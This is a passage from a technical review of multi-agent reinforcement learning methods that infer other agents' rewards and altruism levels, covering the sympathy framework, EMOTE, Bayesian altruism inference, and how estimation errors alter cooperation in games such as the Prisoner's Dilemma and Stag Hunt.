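Because of potential-based shaping, this procedure can infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Adding 5 to every score in one state doesn't change the predicted actions, but with $\gamma = 0.9$, step 2 then assigns 5 more reward for acting in that state and 4.5 less for arriving there.

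The scores also have no natural unit. Senadeera and colleagues therefore multiply the inferred weights by a factor $L$, which makes their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own weights (the $\ell_1$ norm). If the learner's weights are 10 and $-2$ and the inferred ones are 1 and $-3$, the totals are 12 and 4, so $L = 3$ and the inferred weights become 3 and $-9$. The learner then trains on

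$$R_{\text{symp}} = k\,R + (1-k)\,L\,\hat R,$$

where $R$ is its own reward, $\hat R$ is the inferred reward and $k$ is a selfishness weight. Unlike the fixed weight in Empathic DQN, $k$ changes with the situation. It rises towards 1 when an action would leave the other agent much better off than the learner, and falls towards 0 when the other agent would be much worse off.

In one set of tests, the learner is Pac-Man and the other agent is a ghost, which chases Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random. Pac-Man loses 500 points if the ghost catches it, and can earn 50 by harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. The learner inferred that the ghost disliked being harmed, with a weight of $-290$ in the smallest maze and $-150$ in a larger one. It harmed the ghost less often than a selfish Pac-Man and won more often, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn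 than deciding when to attack it.

Other estimates were less plausible. The inferred weight on each time step was $-257$ in the smallest maze and $-224$ in the larger one, while Pac-Man's own weight was $-1$. Rescaling sets the total size of the weights but can't correct how that total is divided among events.

In a second set of tests, only the learner could open a door that the other agent needed. In the first game, the door blocked all of the other agent's pellets, and the learner inferred a weight of 10.8 on the door. In the second, it blocked only one pellet, and the learner inferred a weight of $-2.3$, although an open door still helped the other agent. Part of the difference may arise because the first game counts only the moment the door opens, while the second counts every step it stays open. The learner still opened the door fairly often in the second game because it had inferred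 that the other agent liked eating pellets.

### EMOTE

Senadeera and colleagues later replaced the network in step 1 with EMOTE. In EMOTE, an Imagination Network takes the state $s$ that the other agent sees and produces an altered state $\tilde s$. A copy of the learner's own value network then evaluates $\tilde s$, and the learner uses the result as its estimate of the other agent's values in $s$.

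Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. The other agent moves left towards a red pellet, where the learner would have moved down towards a green one. If the Imagination Network swaps the colours, the learner would also move left. The learner then uses the value it puts on the imagined green pellet to estimate what the red one is worth to the other agent.

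Training adjusts only the Imagination Network, by minimising

$$(1-\delta)\,\text{CE}\big(a,\ \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big) + \delta\,\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert_1 .$$

The first part is a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the learner would be unlikely to take the other agent's actual action $a$ in the altered state. The second part penalises changes to the state. At $\delta = 1$ the network learns to change nothing, which leaves ordinary self-projection. At $\delta = 0$ it may change anything that helps predict the other agent's actions. High values of $\delta$ worked best in practice.

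The tests included two games with a door, as before, and two in which the agents could harm each other. In the harm games, the other agent could attack until the learner stepped on a button, which reversed their roles for a while. The table gives the share of episodes in which each event happened. EMOTE altered the state either cell by cell or as a whole image. The last column gives results for a hand-written rule that swaps the relevant features.

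| Game and event | Selfish | Sympathy framework | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pellet behind door: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| First harm game: other agent harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| First harm game: learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Second harm game: other agent harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
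| Second harm game: learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In the first harm game, where both agents also collected pellets, the sympathy framework failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed, and the learner harmed it almost as often as a selfish agent did. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this failure to the rescaling, which left little weight for anything else because the estimates for time steps and button presses were so large. In the second harm game, where the other agent's only aim was to attack, the framework inferred the dislike and the harm rate fell.

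In both games, EMOTE inferred that the other agent strongly dislikes being harmed. The Imagination Network had learned to reverse the button, so the learner treated the other agent's vulnerable periods like its own. Because the learner loses 50 when it is harmed, it had a suitable value to project onto the other agent.

EMOTE's advantage over other methods is smaller in a game with three agents, where the learner can take pellets that only the others want. A learner using the cell-by-cell version of EMOTE took an average of 1.88 pellets from one agent and 1.25 from the other, compared with 2.38 and 1.66 for a selfish learner. Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, did about as well, at 1.90 and 1.26.

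Senadeera and colleagues present EMOTE as a way to infer a unique reward function, but the uniqueness comes from assuming that whatever the other agent values corresponds to something the learner values. They also judged the inferred rewards partly by how similar they were to the learner's own, and the method is designed to encourage that similarity. They acknowledge that EMOTE may fail if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have little in common with them.

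### When the observed agent cares about others

Both methods attribute everything the other agent does to a single reward function, which is a mistake if that agent has social preferences. Suppose a cook passes a tomato to a colleague. The cook may get reward from passing tomatoes, or may want the colleague to get reward from cooking them. These explanations lead to different predictions when the next colleague has no use for tomatoes. If a spiteful cook blocks the stove, an observer may infer that the cook finds blocking stoves rewarding, and a prosocial observer might help the cook block them.

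The mixture can also distort the observer's concern for a neighbour. Suppose the neighbour maximises $r_j + \lambda r_i$, where $r_j$ is its own reward and $r_i$ is the observer's. An observer that takes this whole sum for the neighbour's reward, and weighs it equally with its own, will maximise

$$r_i + (r_j + \lambda r_i) = (1+\lambda)\,r_i + r_j .$$

If the neighbour is altruistic, with $\lambda = 1$, the observer becomes more selfish and gives its own reward twice the weight of the neighbour's. If the neighbour is spiteful, with $\lambda = -0.5$, the observer becomes more generous and gives its own reward only half the weight of the neighbour's.

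People often have to distinguish such motives. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) models how an observer might infer that one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies the problem in a simpler setting, where a person chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Someone who chooses 3 each over 4 for themselves and 1 for the stranger may value the stranger's payoff or dislike being ahead. A further choice between 3 each and 2 for themselves with 5 for the stranger could separate the two motives, since only someone who values the stranger's payoff would have reason to pick the second option.

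Stanley and colleagues draw the payoffs at random so that some choices reveal a person's motives. Their model starts with a probability distribution over how much a person might weigh each motive. After every choice, it raises the probability of the weights that made the choice likely. The model predicted participants' guesses about one another better than models that sorted people into types. But it is given both payoffs in advance. An agent that has to infer its neighbours' rewards faces a harder problem, because it isn't told how much a neighbour's action benefits anyone.

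### Separating altruism from reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer the agents' rewards and their concern for others together. They assume that agent $i$, in a group of $n$, maximises

$$R_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level. At $\lambda_i = 1$, the agent gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own. At 0 it is selfish, and at $-1$ it values the others' losses as much as its own gains. This is the shared reward formula, except that it uses current rewards instead of traces and allows negative weights.

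If the group is in a quantal response equilibrium, each agent's choices satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \pi_i(a\mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\mid s,a] - V_i(s),$$

where $\bar r_k(s)$ is the average reward that agent $k$ earns in state $s$ and $V_i$ is the value of a state to agent $i$. An observer can estimate the left side from how often the agent takes each action. Everything on the right apart from $\gamma$ is unknown. Since $\bar r_k(s)$ doesn't depend on $i$'s current action, an altruist can only help by steering the group towards states where the others earn more.

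An observer who sees only one group's behaviour cannot determine the agents' rewards, even knowing every altruism level, because potential-based shaping again applies. For any function $h$, the observer can add $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a] - h(s)$ to an agent's reward, adjust the values to match, and predict the same behaviour.

Villin and Dimitrakakis resolve the ambiguity by watching the agent in a second group. New partners act differently, so the same action leads to different next states, much as it would in a new environment. A false change to the agent's reward now has to fit both groups. If $h$ hides the change in group $g$ and $h'$ hides it in group $g'$, then for every state and action

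$$h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_g[h(s')\mid s,a] = h'(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g'}[h'(s')\mid s,a].$$

Setting $h$ and $h'$ to the same constant always satisfies these equations, and the rank condition requires that there be no other solutions. The equations have $2|S|$ unknowns, one value of $h$ and one of $h'$ for each of the $|S|$ states, so their matrix must have rank $2|S|-1$. If the new partners act exactly like the old ones, any $h = h'$ satisfies the equations, so the condition fails and the second group adds no information.

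Observing a selfish agent in two suitable groups is enough to recover its reward up to a constant. If the agent cares about its partners, errors in the estimates of their rewards can offset an error in the estimate of its own, so the observer must see every agent in two suitable groups. Three groups can be enough when there is one more agent than a group can hold. For example, three chefs who work in pairs each appear in two of the three possible pairs.

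The main theorem is that the same observations also reveal the altruism levels exactly. Suppose the observer's estimate of $\lambda_i$ is wrong. The error changes the predicted benefit of reaching states where the partners earn more, and something else has to cancel that change:

- The values $V_i$ can't, because the rank condition allows them to change only by a constant.
- The agent's own reward can't, because the change needed depends on its partners and would differ between the two groups.
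- The partners' rewards could, if the observer multiplied them all by the right factor. But that would change how the partners themselves should behave, and their observed behaviour rules it out.

The proof considers these possibilities one at a time and concludes that no combination of them works either. It also assumes that the partners' average reward varies between states. If it didn't, altruism wouldn't affect behaviour, so observation couldn't reveal it. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows $\eta$. An observer who didn't know it couldn't distinguish the true values from doubled rewards and a halved $\eta$, which predict the same behaviour. The constant that remains doesn't affect the observed agent's choices, but it can matter to an observer that compares the inferred reward with its own.

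### Two ways to estimate both

In practice, an observer has limited data and can't easily check the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over rewards and altruism levels and updates it with the behaviour of all the groups.

A direct method assumes that the agents play an exact quantal response equilibrium. For each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, it computes the equilibrium and how likely the observed actions would be under it. This is slow because each candidate requires solving a new game.

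The two-step method first estimates the policies from the observed actions alone. It then favours candidate rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal, giving each candidate a weight of $e^{-c\Delta}$. The gap $\Delta$ measures how far the policies are from an equilibrium, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two gaps. The best-response gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to another policy. The stability gap compares each agent's policy with the one that the exponential rule would produce, given how the others behave, and is quicker to compute.

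The test games were randomly generated and had 512 states, with three of four agents playing at a time. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group of three or divided among the four possible groups. The errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group | Computing time, four groups |
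|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 s |
| Two-step, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 s |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 s |

Altruism levels in these games ranged from $-5$ to 5. If a random guess is a uniform draw from that range, an error of 0.024 means the estimated level is typically off by about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 means it is off by about 2.4. Watching several groups also cut the two-step method's error in the rewards to about a seventh.

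The direct method did well even with one group, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The prior may have ruled out many alternative rewards that behaviour alone could not. This advantage didn't carry over to four-player games, where the method was less reliable. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly uniform, both methods' estimates were no better than random guesses.

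### A kitchen with spiteful chefs

The second experiment tested whether an agent could use the estimates to help another agent. It used three chefs in a game based on the video game *Overcooked*, with two working at a time. One gets reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All three are selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between $-0.25$ and 0, so they sometimes get in each other's way. After observing the chefs, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one with an AI partner that maximised the inferred reward of the chef it replaced, plus the remaining chef's inferred reward multiplied by a chosen altruism level. They then compared the remaining chef's return with its return when its partner knew the true rewards.

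Averaged over the full range of altruism levels, the error in the chef's return was 0.025 when the two-step method had watched all three pairs and 0.330 when it had watched only one. Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning, a rival method that also learned from one pair, had an error of 0.450. With the rival method, making the AI partner more altruistic did not raise the chef's return and sometimes lowered it, because the partner was trying to help with something the chef didn't want. Most of the improvement over the rival seems to come from watching several pairs, since the two-step method did only somewhat better than the rival when both learned from one pair.

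The experiment depends more on the inferred rewards than on the inferred altruism levels, because Villin and Dimitrakakis set the AI partner's altruism themselves. The two-step method's altruism error was 0.008. If random guessing again means a uniform draw between $-5$ and 5, this corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is about the width of the range of the chefs' true levels. The method's estimates were good enough to show that the chefs were close to selfish, but probably not which chef was the most spiteful.

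These games are small. The kitchen has 3,420 states and was the largest that fitted in the computer's graphics memory. The methods store a separate reward for each state and action instead of using a neural network, and they need a model of how actions change the state. The demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the exponential rule, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on people, or on agents that deliberately mislead.

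Villin and Dimitrakakis also have to assume that the demonstrators already know one another's rewards, because an agent still learning what its partners wanted would change its behaviour as it learned. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other well. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) relaxes the assumption for a simulated search-and-rescue team. Its members hold beliefs about which of several reward profiles a teammate has, but the designer has to write those profiles in advance. When every agent is estimating the others' rewards, an altruist with a poor estimate may look selfish or even spiteful, and its behaviour will change as the estimate improves, even if its altruism level stays the same.

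## How an error in the estimate changes what the agent wants

An agent that works from inferred rewards has a different objective from a true-reward agent, because its mistakes become part of what it maximises. Some mistakes leave its choices untouched, while others of the same size reverse them. Suppose a neighbour gets a reward of 1 for each apple and 0 otherwise. An observer's estimate can go wrong in at least five ways:

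- A constant shift adds the same amount to every estimate, so an apple counts as 1.5 and an empty step as 0.5.
- A wrong scale multiplies every estimate, so an apple counts as 0.8.
- Random noise makes the estimate too high on some steps and too low on others, but right on average.
- Smoothing replaces varying rewards with their average, so a sweet apple worth 2 and a sour one worth 0 both count as 1.
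- A wrong sign turns a gain into a loss, so an apple counts as −1.

Reward models trained by regression tend to produce noise and smoothing. Inverse reinforcement learning is more prone to shifts and wrong scales, because behaviour often doesn't determine the offset or scale of a reward. In the model that Villin and Dimitrakakis use, for example, an observer that assumes an agent is twice as altruistic as it really is can still explain the agent's choices by halving the rewards it infers for the agent's partners.

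Where no source appears, the results below are direct arithmetic on the formulas, not published findings.

### A single choice

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Suppose also that an agent expects its partner to cooperate. If the agent adds $w$ times the partner's payoff to its own, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates when $w$ is at least 2/3. If the agent is inequity-averse, it subtracts $\beta$ times its lead over the partner from its own payoff. Cooperating is then worth 3, because the players tie, and defecting is worth $5 - 5\beta$, because the agent ends up 5 ahead. It therefore cooperates when $\beta$ is at least 0.4.

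The table gives the smallest weight at which each agent cooperates when its estimate of the partner's payoff is wrong.

| Estimate of the partner's payoff | Shared reward: smallest $w$ | Inequity aversion: smallest $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 too high in every outcome | 0.67 | $(2+\alpha)/4$ |
| 1 too low in every outcome | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 20% too low | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 20% too high | 0.56 | $0.40 + 0.12\alpha$ |
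| Sign reversed | none | none |

With correct estimates, a shared-reward agent with $w = 0.8$ cooperates. If it underestimates the other player's payoffs by 20%, cooperating when the other player cooperates seems worth $3 + 0.8 \times 2.4 = 4.92$, less than the 5 from defecting, so it defects. An error of the same constant $c$ in every outcome adds $wc$ to the value of both options, so it doesn't change the agent's choice. But if the estimate were 1 too low only when both players cooperate, the agent would need a $w$ of at least 1 to cooperate.

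A shift in the estimate can change an inequity-averse agent's choice only if it is an overestimate. If the agent overestimates its partner's reward by 1, it thinks that cooperating leaves it 1 behind, for a utility of $3 - \alpha$, and that defecting puts it 4 ahead, for a utility of $5 - 4\beta$. If it underestimates the reward by 1, it thinks it is 1 ahead after cooperating and 6 ahead after defecting. Both options lose an extra $\beta$, so the choice stays the same. The directions differ because the true rewards are tied after cooperation, and the weight on the gap is $\alpha$ when the agent thinks it is behind and $\beta$ when it thinks it is ahead.

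The overestimate can prevent cooperation. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, explain that $\alpha$ is usually larger than $\beta$ because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also restrict $\beta$ to between 0 and 1, since an agent with a higher $\beta$ would throw away its own payoff just to reduce its lead over the other agent. Within those limits, an agent that overestimates its partner's reward by 1 cooperates only if $\beta$ is above 2/3, and never if $\alpha$ is above 2.

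With the sign reversed, more concern makes the outcome worse. The shared-reward agent sees an advantage of $2 + 3w$ in defecting, which grows with $w$. This could explain why, in the kitchen experiment by Villin and Dimitrakakis, a partner working from badly inferred rewards sometimes did more damage as its altruism increased.

### Dividing a sum

An underestimate can also make an agent more generous. De Jong and colleagues tested inequity-averse learning agents in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other may reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In some runs they switched off rejection, so the proposer could keep whatever it wanted. In theory, the proposer should then give away half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if $\beta$ is below 0.5. The agents did almost exactly this, keeping an average of 50.1 out of 100 at $\beta = 0.7$ and all 100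 at $\beta = 0.3$.

If the proposer values the other player's money at only 80% of its true worth, it sees a tie when it keeps 44.4 and gives away 55.6, because $0.8 \times 55.6 = 44.4$. If $\beta$ is high enough for it to share at all (now above 0.56), it gives away more than half. A shared-reward agent with the same estimate would have less reason to give anything, because the other player seems to gain less from the money. Underestimating the other player's rewards also makes that player look worse off, which is why a proposer that shares gives more.

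### Noise and averages

Estimation errors build up in the reward trace. If each step keeps 0.9 of the previous trace, a steady overestimate of 0.1 per step grows to an error of 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step grows only to a standard deviation of about 0.23, because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

Noise that averages zero leaves the expected shared-reward term unchanged, although it makes learning less steady. It does change the expected inequity term. Suppose two agents are exactly level, but the observer's estimate of the gap is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. Half the time the observer thinks it is behind and pays $\alpha$ times the apparent gap, and half the time it thinks it is ahead and pays $\beta$ times the gap. The average penalty is

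$$\frac{(\alpha+\beta)\,s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,(\alpha+\beta)\,s,$$

although the true penalty is zero. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the values in most of de Jong and colleagues' experiments, and $s = 1$, this comes to 0.36. A larger group doesn't dilute it. The formula averages over the other agents, and each comparison adds the same expected penalty.

The false penalty is largest at a tie. It falls to about a fifth of that size when the true gap equals $s$, and almost vanishes at $2s$. Noise therefore lowers the agent's utility more for equal outcomes than for unequal ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, it raises the smallest $\beta$ at which the agent cooperates from 0.40 to 0.49, because only cooperating leads to a tie.

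Noise also changes the gap that the agent prefers. An agent that minds being behind more than being ahead can lower its average penalty by keeping a small lead, which makes it less likely to think it is behind. The average penalty is lowest when the agent wrongly thinks it is behind with probability $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the weights above, that probability is one third and the lead is about $0.43s$.

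Smoothing has the opposite effect. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the inequity term for a mean reward can differ from the term for the actual rewards. Suppose the observer always earns 1, while its neighbour's apples look identical but give 2 or 0 with equal probability. The observer is behind by 1 half the time and ahead by 1 otherwise, so the average penalty should be $(\alpha+\beta)/2$. If the model predicts 1 for every apple, the two rewards always appear equal and the calculated penalty is zero.

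For any given reward of the observer's own, replacing the neighbour's reward with its mean can only lower the expected penalty, because the penalty curve bends upwards where the two rewards are equal. The hidden inequality can also be systematic. If one neighbour's trees bear only sweet apples and another's only sour ones, the model estimates the same reward for both neighbours for the same number of apples. Even if their estimated total is right, a shared-reward agent would see no benefit in leading the second neighbour to a sweet tree.

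A designer who averages estimates to reduce noise may therefore remove a false penalty and hide a real inequality at the same time.

### How much value an error can cost

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the error in a shared-reward agent's estimate of a policy's value is limited. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ to an agent that adds $w$ times another agent's reward to its own, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the value it calculates from inferred rewards. If no reward estimate is off by more than $e$, each step contributes an error of at most $we$ before discounting. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ differ by at most $we/(1-\gamma)$ for any policy.

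Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true rewards and $\hat\pi$ the best for the inferred ones. The value lost by following $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big] \le \frac{2we}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and third brackets are each at most $we/(1-\gamma)$. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the inferred rewards. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same comparison for a single agent with a slightly altered reward.

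With $w = 0.5$, $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 10, which is what an agent would earn by eating one apple every ten steps forever. This is a worst case. Any constant part of the error has no effect on the limit, so an estimate that is always between 4.9 and 5.1 too high has the same limit as one that is off by at most 0.1. If the social term uses a trace that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, an error of 0.1 per step can accumulate to 1, which raises the limit to 100.

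The limit applies to the agent's own objective, and the other agent can lose much more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $w = 0.8$, cooperating is truly worth 5.4 to the agent and defecting is worth 5. An agent that defects because it underestimates its partner's reward by 20% loses 0.4 by its own objective, while its partner's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

### When the other agents are learning too

The derivation compares two policies in the same environment. If the other agents are learning, changing one agent's policy changes what they do, so the environment is no longer the same for both policies and the limit no longer holds.

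In the earlier Stag Hunt, hunting together pays 2, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays $-3$. Players who weigh both payoffs equally hunt if they believe their partner will hunt with probability at least 0.4. Suppose each player infers that a partner left to hunt alone gets $-2.8$ instead of $-3$. Foraging now looks slightly less harmful to a partner who hunts, so the threshold rises to 0.408. Two players who both start with a belief of 0.405 will forage, see each other forage, and keep foraging. With correct estimates, they would have hunted together.

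The error of 0.2 reduces each player's objective from 2 to 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss is 100, while the upper bound from the formula for fixed partners is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2/0.01 = 20$. The example works only if the starting belief is very close to the threshold, but a larger error would affect a wider range of beliefs.

Game theory offers a weaker guarantee. An $\epsilon$-equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves that if every payoff in an estimated game is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, every equilibrium of the true game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated one. The same argument shows that every equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true one, and *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for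 Integer Programming Games* (2024) proves this for the games it studies.

This guarantee limits what a player could gain by switching, but not how badly the group does. Foraging together is an exact equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so neither of the players above would gain by switching alone. The same problem can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players have $w = 0.8$. With correct estimates, each does best by cooperating whatever the other does. If both underestimate the other's payoffs by 20%, each prefers to defect against a cooperator (5 against 4.92) but still prefers to cooperate with a defector (3.2 against 1.64). It is then an equilibrium for one to defect and the other to cooperate, which gives the defector a true payoff of 5 and the cooperator 0. The estimated objectives are off by at most 0.8, so by the theorem neither player could raise its true objective by more than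 1.6 by switching. The defector could in fact raise its true objective by only 0.4.

The policies may not resemble an exact equilibrium of the true game. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that an $\epsilon$-equilibrium need not be near an exact one.

### Episodes that can end early

Adding a constant to the estimated reward at every step leaves a shared-reward agent's choices unchanged only if those choices don't affect the number of steps in the episode. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to lengthen the episode if the constant is positive and to shorten it if the constant is negative, because each step adds the constant to its total reward.

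In Escape Room, an episode ends when agents leave through the door or after five steps. Mohamed and colleagues had to treat these two endings differently in their calculations. Suppose an agent with $w = 1$ adds the others' average reward to its own and overestimates each neighbour's reward by 1 per step. This example ignores traces and discounting for simplicity. If the agent and two others pull the lever on the first step, it loses 1 and the other four get an average of 4.5. It overestimates that average as 5.5, so it estimates a total of 4.5. If nobody ever pulls the lever, all the true rewards are zero, but the agent estimates an average of 1 for its neighbours on each of the five steps. That gives a total of 5, so the agent prefers that everyone stay in the room.

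A negative shift has the opposite effect. If an episode ends when an agent starves or gets hurt, an observer that underestimates the other agent's reward at every step by enough would prefer to let the episode end.

### Comparing one agent's rewards with another's

An estimate can be too high or on the wrong scale only if there is a correct shift and scale. For one agent alone there may not be, since adding a constant to its rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change its best policy, as long as it can't change the length of the episode. A social preference combines several agents' rewards in one formula, so they must be made comparable in some way.

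Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another, so any such claim rests on a value judgement. Social choice theorists, notably Amartya Sen in the 1970s, later studied which comparisons each way of judging a group's welfare requires. Weighing one person's gain against another's loss requires comparable units of utility, while saying who is better off requires comparable levels.

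Shared reward requires only comparable units. Adding a separate constant for each agent changes the total but not which outcome has the highest total. If one agent's rewards are in cents and another's in dollars, though, the first agent counts a hundred times too much. Identifying the worst-off agent requires comparable levels. Inequity aversion requires both, because it depends on who is ahead and by how much. The leftover constant in the theorem by Villin and Dimitrakakis is therefore harmless to a shared-reward agent in episodes of fixed length, but not to an inequity-averse one.

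The older form of social value orientation also needs a meaningful zero. It computes an angle from the ratio of the others' average trace to the agent's own, and Demir and colleagues point out that negative rewards make this angle ambiguous. An agent with a trace of 10 among others averaging $-8$ gets the same angle, $-38.7$ degrees, as an agent with $-10$ among others averaging 8. The first is doing well while the others suffer, and the second is in the opposite position.

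Even correct levels may be the wrong ones to compare. Demir and colleagues describe two prisoners, one with an earlier conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence:

| Outcome | First prisoner | Second prisoner (earlier conviction) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year | 6 years |
| Only the second defects | 3 years | 5 years |
| Only the first defects | 0 years | 8 years |
| Both defect | 2 years | 7 years |

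The second prisoner is worse off than a cooperating partner even after betraying them. If the second prisoner is inequity-averse, cooperating with a cooperator is worth $-6 - 5\alpha$ and defecting against one is worth $-5 - 2\alpha$. Defecting is therefore better at any $\alpha$, and a stronger aversion to inequality increases its advantage. Without the extra five years, the same prisoner would cooperate with a cooperator once $\beta$ reached 1/3.

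Demir and colleagues propose to score each agent by where its reward falls within its own range. Both prisoners then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting alone, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation becomes a tie, and the second prisoner comes out ahead by betraying the first. In longer games, their method applies the same scoring to reward traces. An agent scores 0 when its trace is at its lowest so far, 1 when it is at its highest, and proportionally in between. If the trace has ranged from 2 to 10 and now stands at 4, the score is 0.25.

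This removes any fixed shift or scale from the traces, so it would also correct two of the five errors. But it assumes that every agent's best and worst moments matter equally. An agent whose trace is at its highest so far, 1, scores the same as a neighbour whose trace is at its highest so far, 50. The second prisoner's extra five years also disappear from the comparison. Ignoring these differences makes sense if the aim is to judge who cooperated, but less so if the aim is to help whoever is worst off. The sympathy framework makes a similar assumption about units when it rescales another agent's inferred weights to the same total as the learner's own.

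Self-projection avoids the problem of units and levels because the observer measures everyone with its own reward function, but this measures the wrong thing when other agents' reward functions differ from the observer's. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended interpersonal comparisons, thought that a person making one should imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In self-projection, the observer imagines only the circumstances. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover something closer to the tastes, but it doesn't determine how much one agent's satisfaction should count relative to another's.

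## Whether agents still cooperate on estimated rewards

In theory, a small error in an inferred reward can stop a group from cooperating. Mohamed and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training groups in Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In their main experiments, all agents had the same reward function and each saw the whole map. These conditions suit self-projection, because an agent lacks only the others' rewards.

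### The experiment

Every agent learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents share no neural networks and exchange no messages. They come in four kinds:

- A selfish agent learns only from its own reward.
- A true-reward agent adds a social preference to its reward, and computes it from the others' true rewards.
- A reward estimator also adds a social preference to its reward, but computes it from inferred rewards.
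- An update estimator leaves its reward unchanged, and uses inferred rewards to decide how much to learn from each of its actions.

Apart from the selfish agent, each kind has three versions, one for shared reward, one for social value orientation and one for inequity aversion.

Mohamed and colleagues tuned each version on three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. They scored each setting by its average result minus one standard deviation, which favours settings that work well on all three seeds. They then trained each version from scratch with its best-scoring setting on eight new seeds, and the results below are averages over those runs. Training lasted 500,000 steps in Escape Room and 5 million in the other two games.

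The collective return measures how much a group produces, but not who receives it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the return of the poorest agent and the Nash welfare, which is a geometric mean of the agents' returns:

$$\text{NW} = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1+R_i)\right]^{1/N} - 1 .$$

$R_i$ is agent $i$'s average return per episode at the end of training, with negative values counted as zero. If five agents each receive 300, the Nash welfare is 300. If three receive 500 and two receive nothing, the collective return is still 1,500, but the Nash welfare is only about 41. Agents that take turns at a costly job count as equal, because each $R_i$ is an average over many episodes. In Escape Room, the calculation first adds 5 to every return, so a group that earns nothing scores 5.

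Each version was tuned twice, once to maximise collective return and once to maximise Nash welfare. The results below use the settings chosen for collective return unless stated otherwise.

### Where the estimate enters learning

A PPO agent has a policy and a critic, a network that predicts the agent's return from its current observation. An action's advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic's prediction, and it is negative if the outcome was worse. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

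An agent that estimates other agents' rewards trains on $r_i + F_i$, where $F_i$ is the social preference. Its critic learns to predict this combined reward, so a bad estimate distorts both the critic and the advantage.

An update estimator's critic learns only from the agent's own reward. The agent then uses this critic to judge what happens to its neighbours. For a neighbour $j$ that moves from observation $o_j$ to $o_j'$, it computes

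$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j),$$

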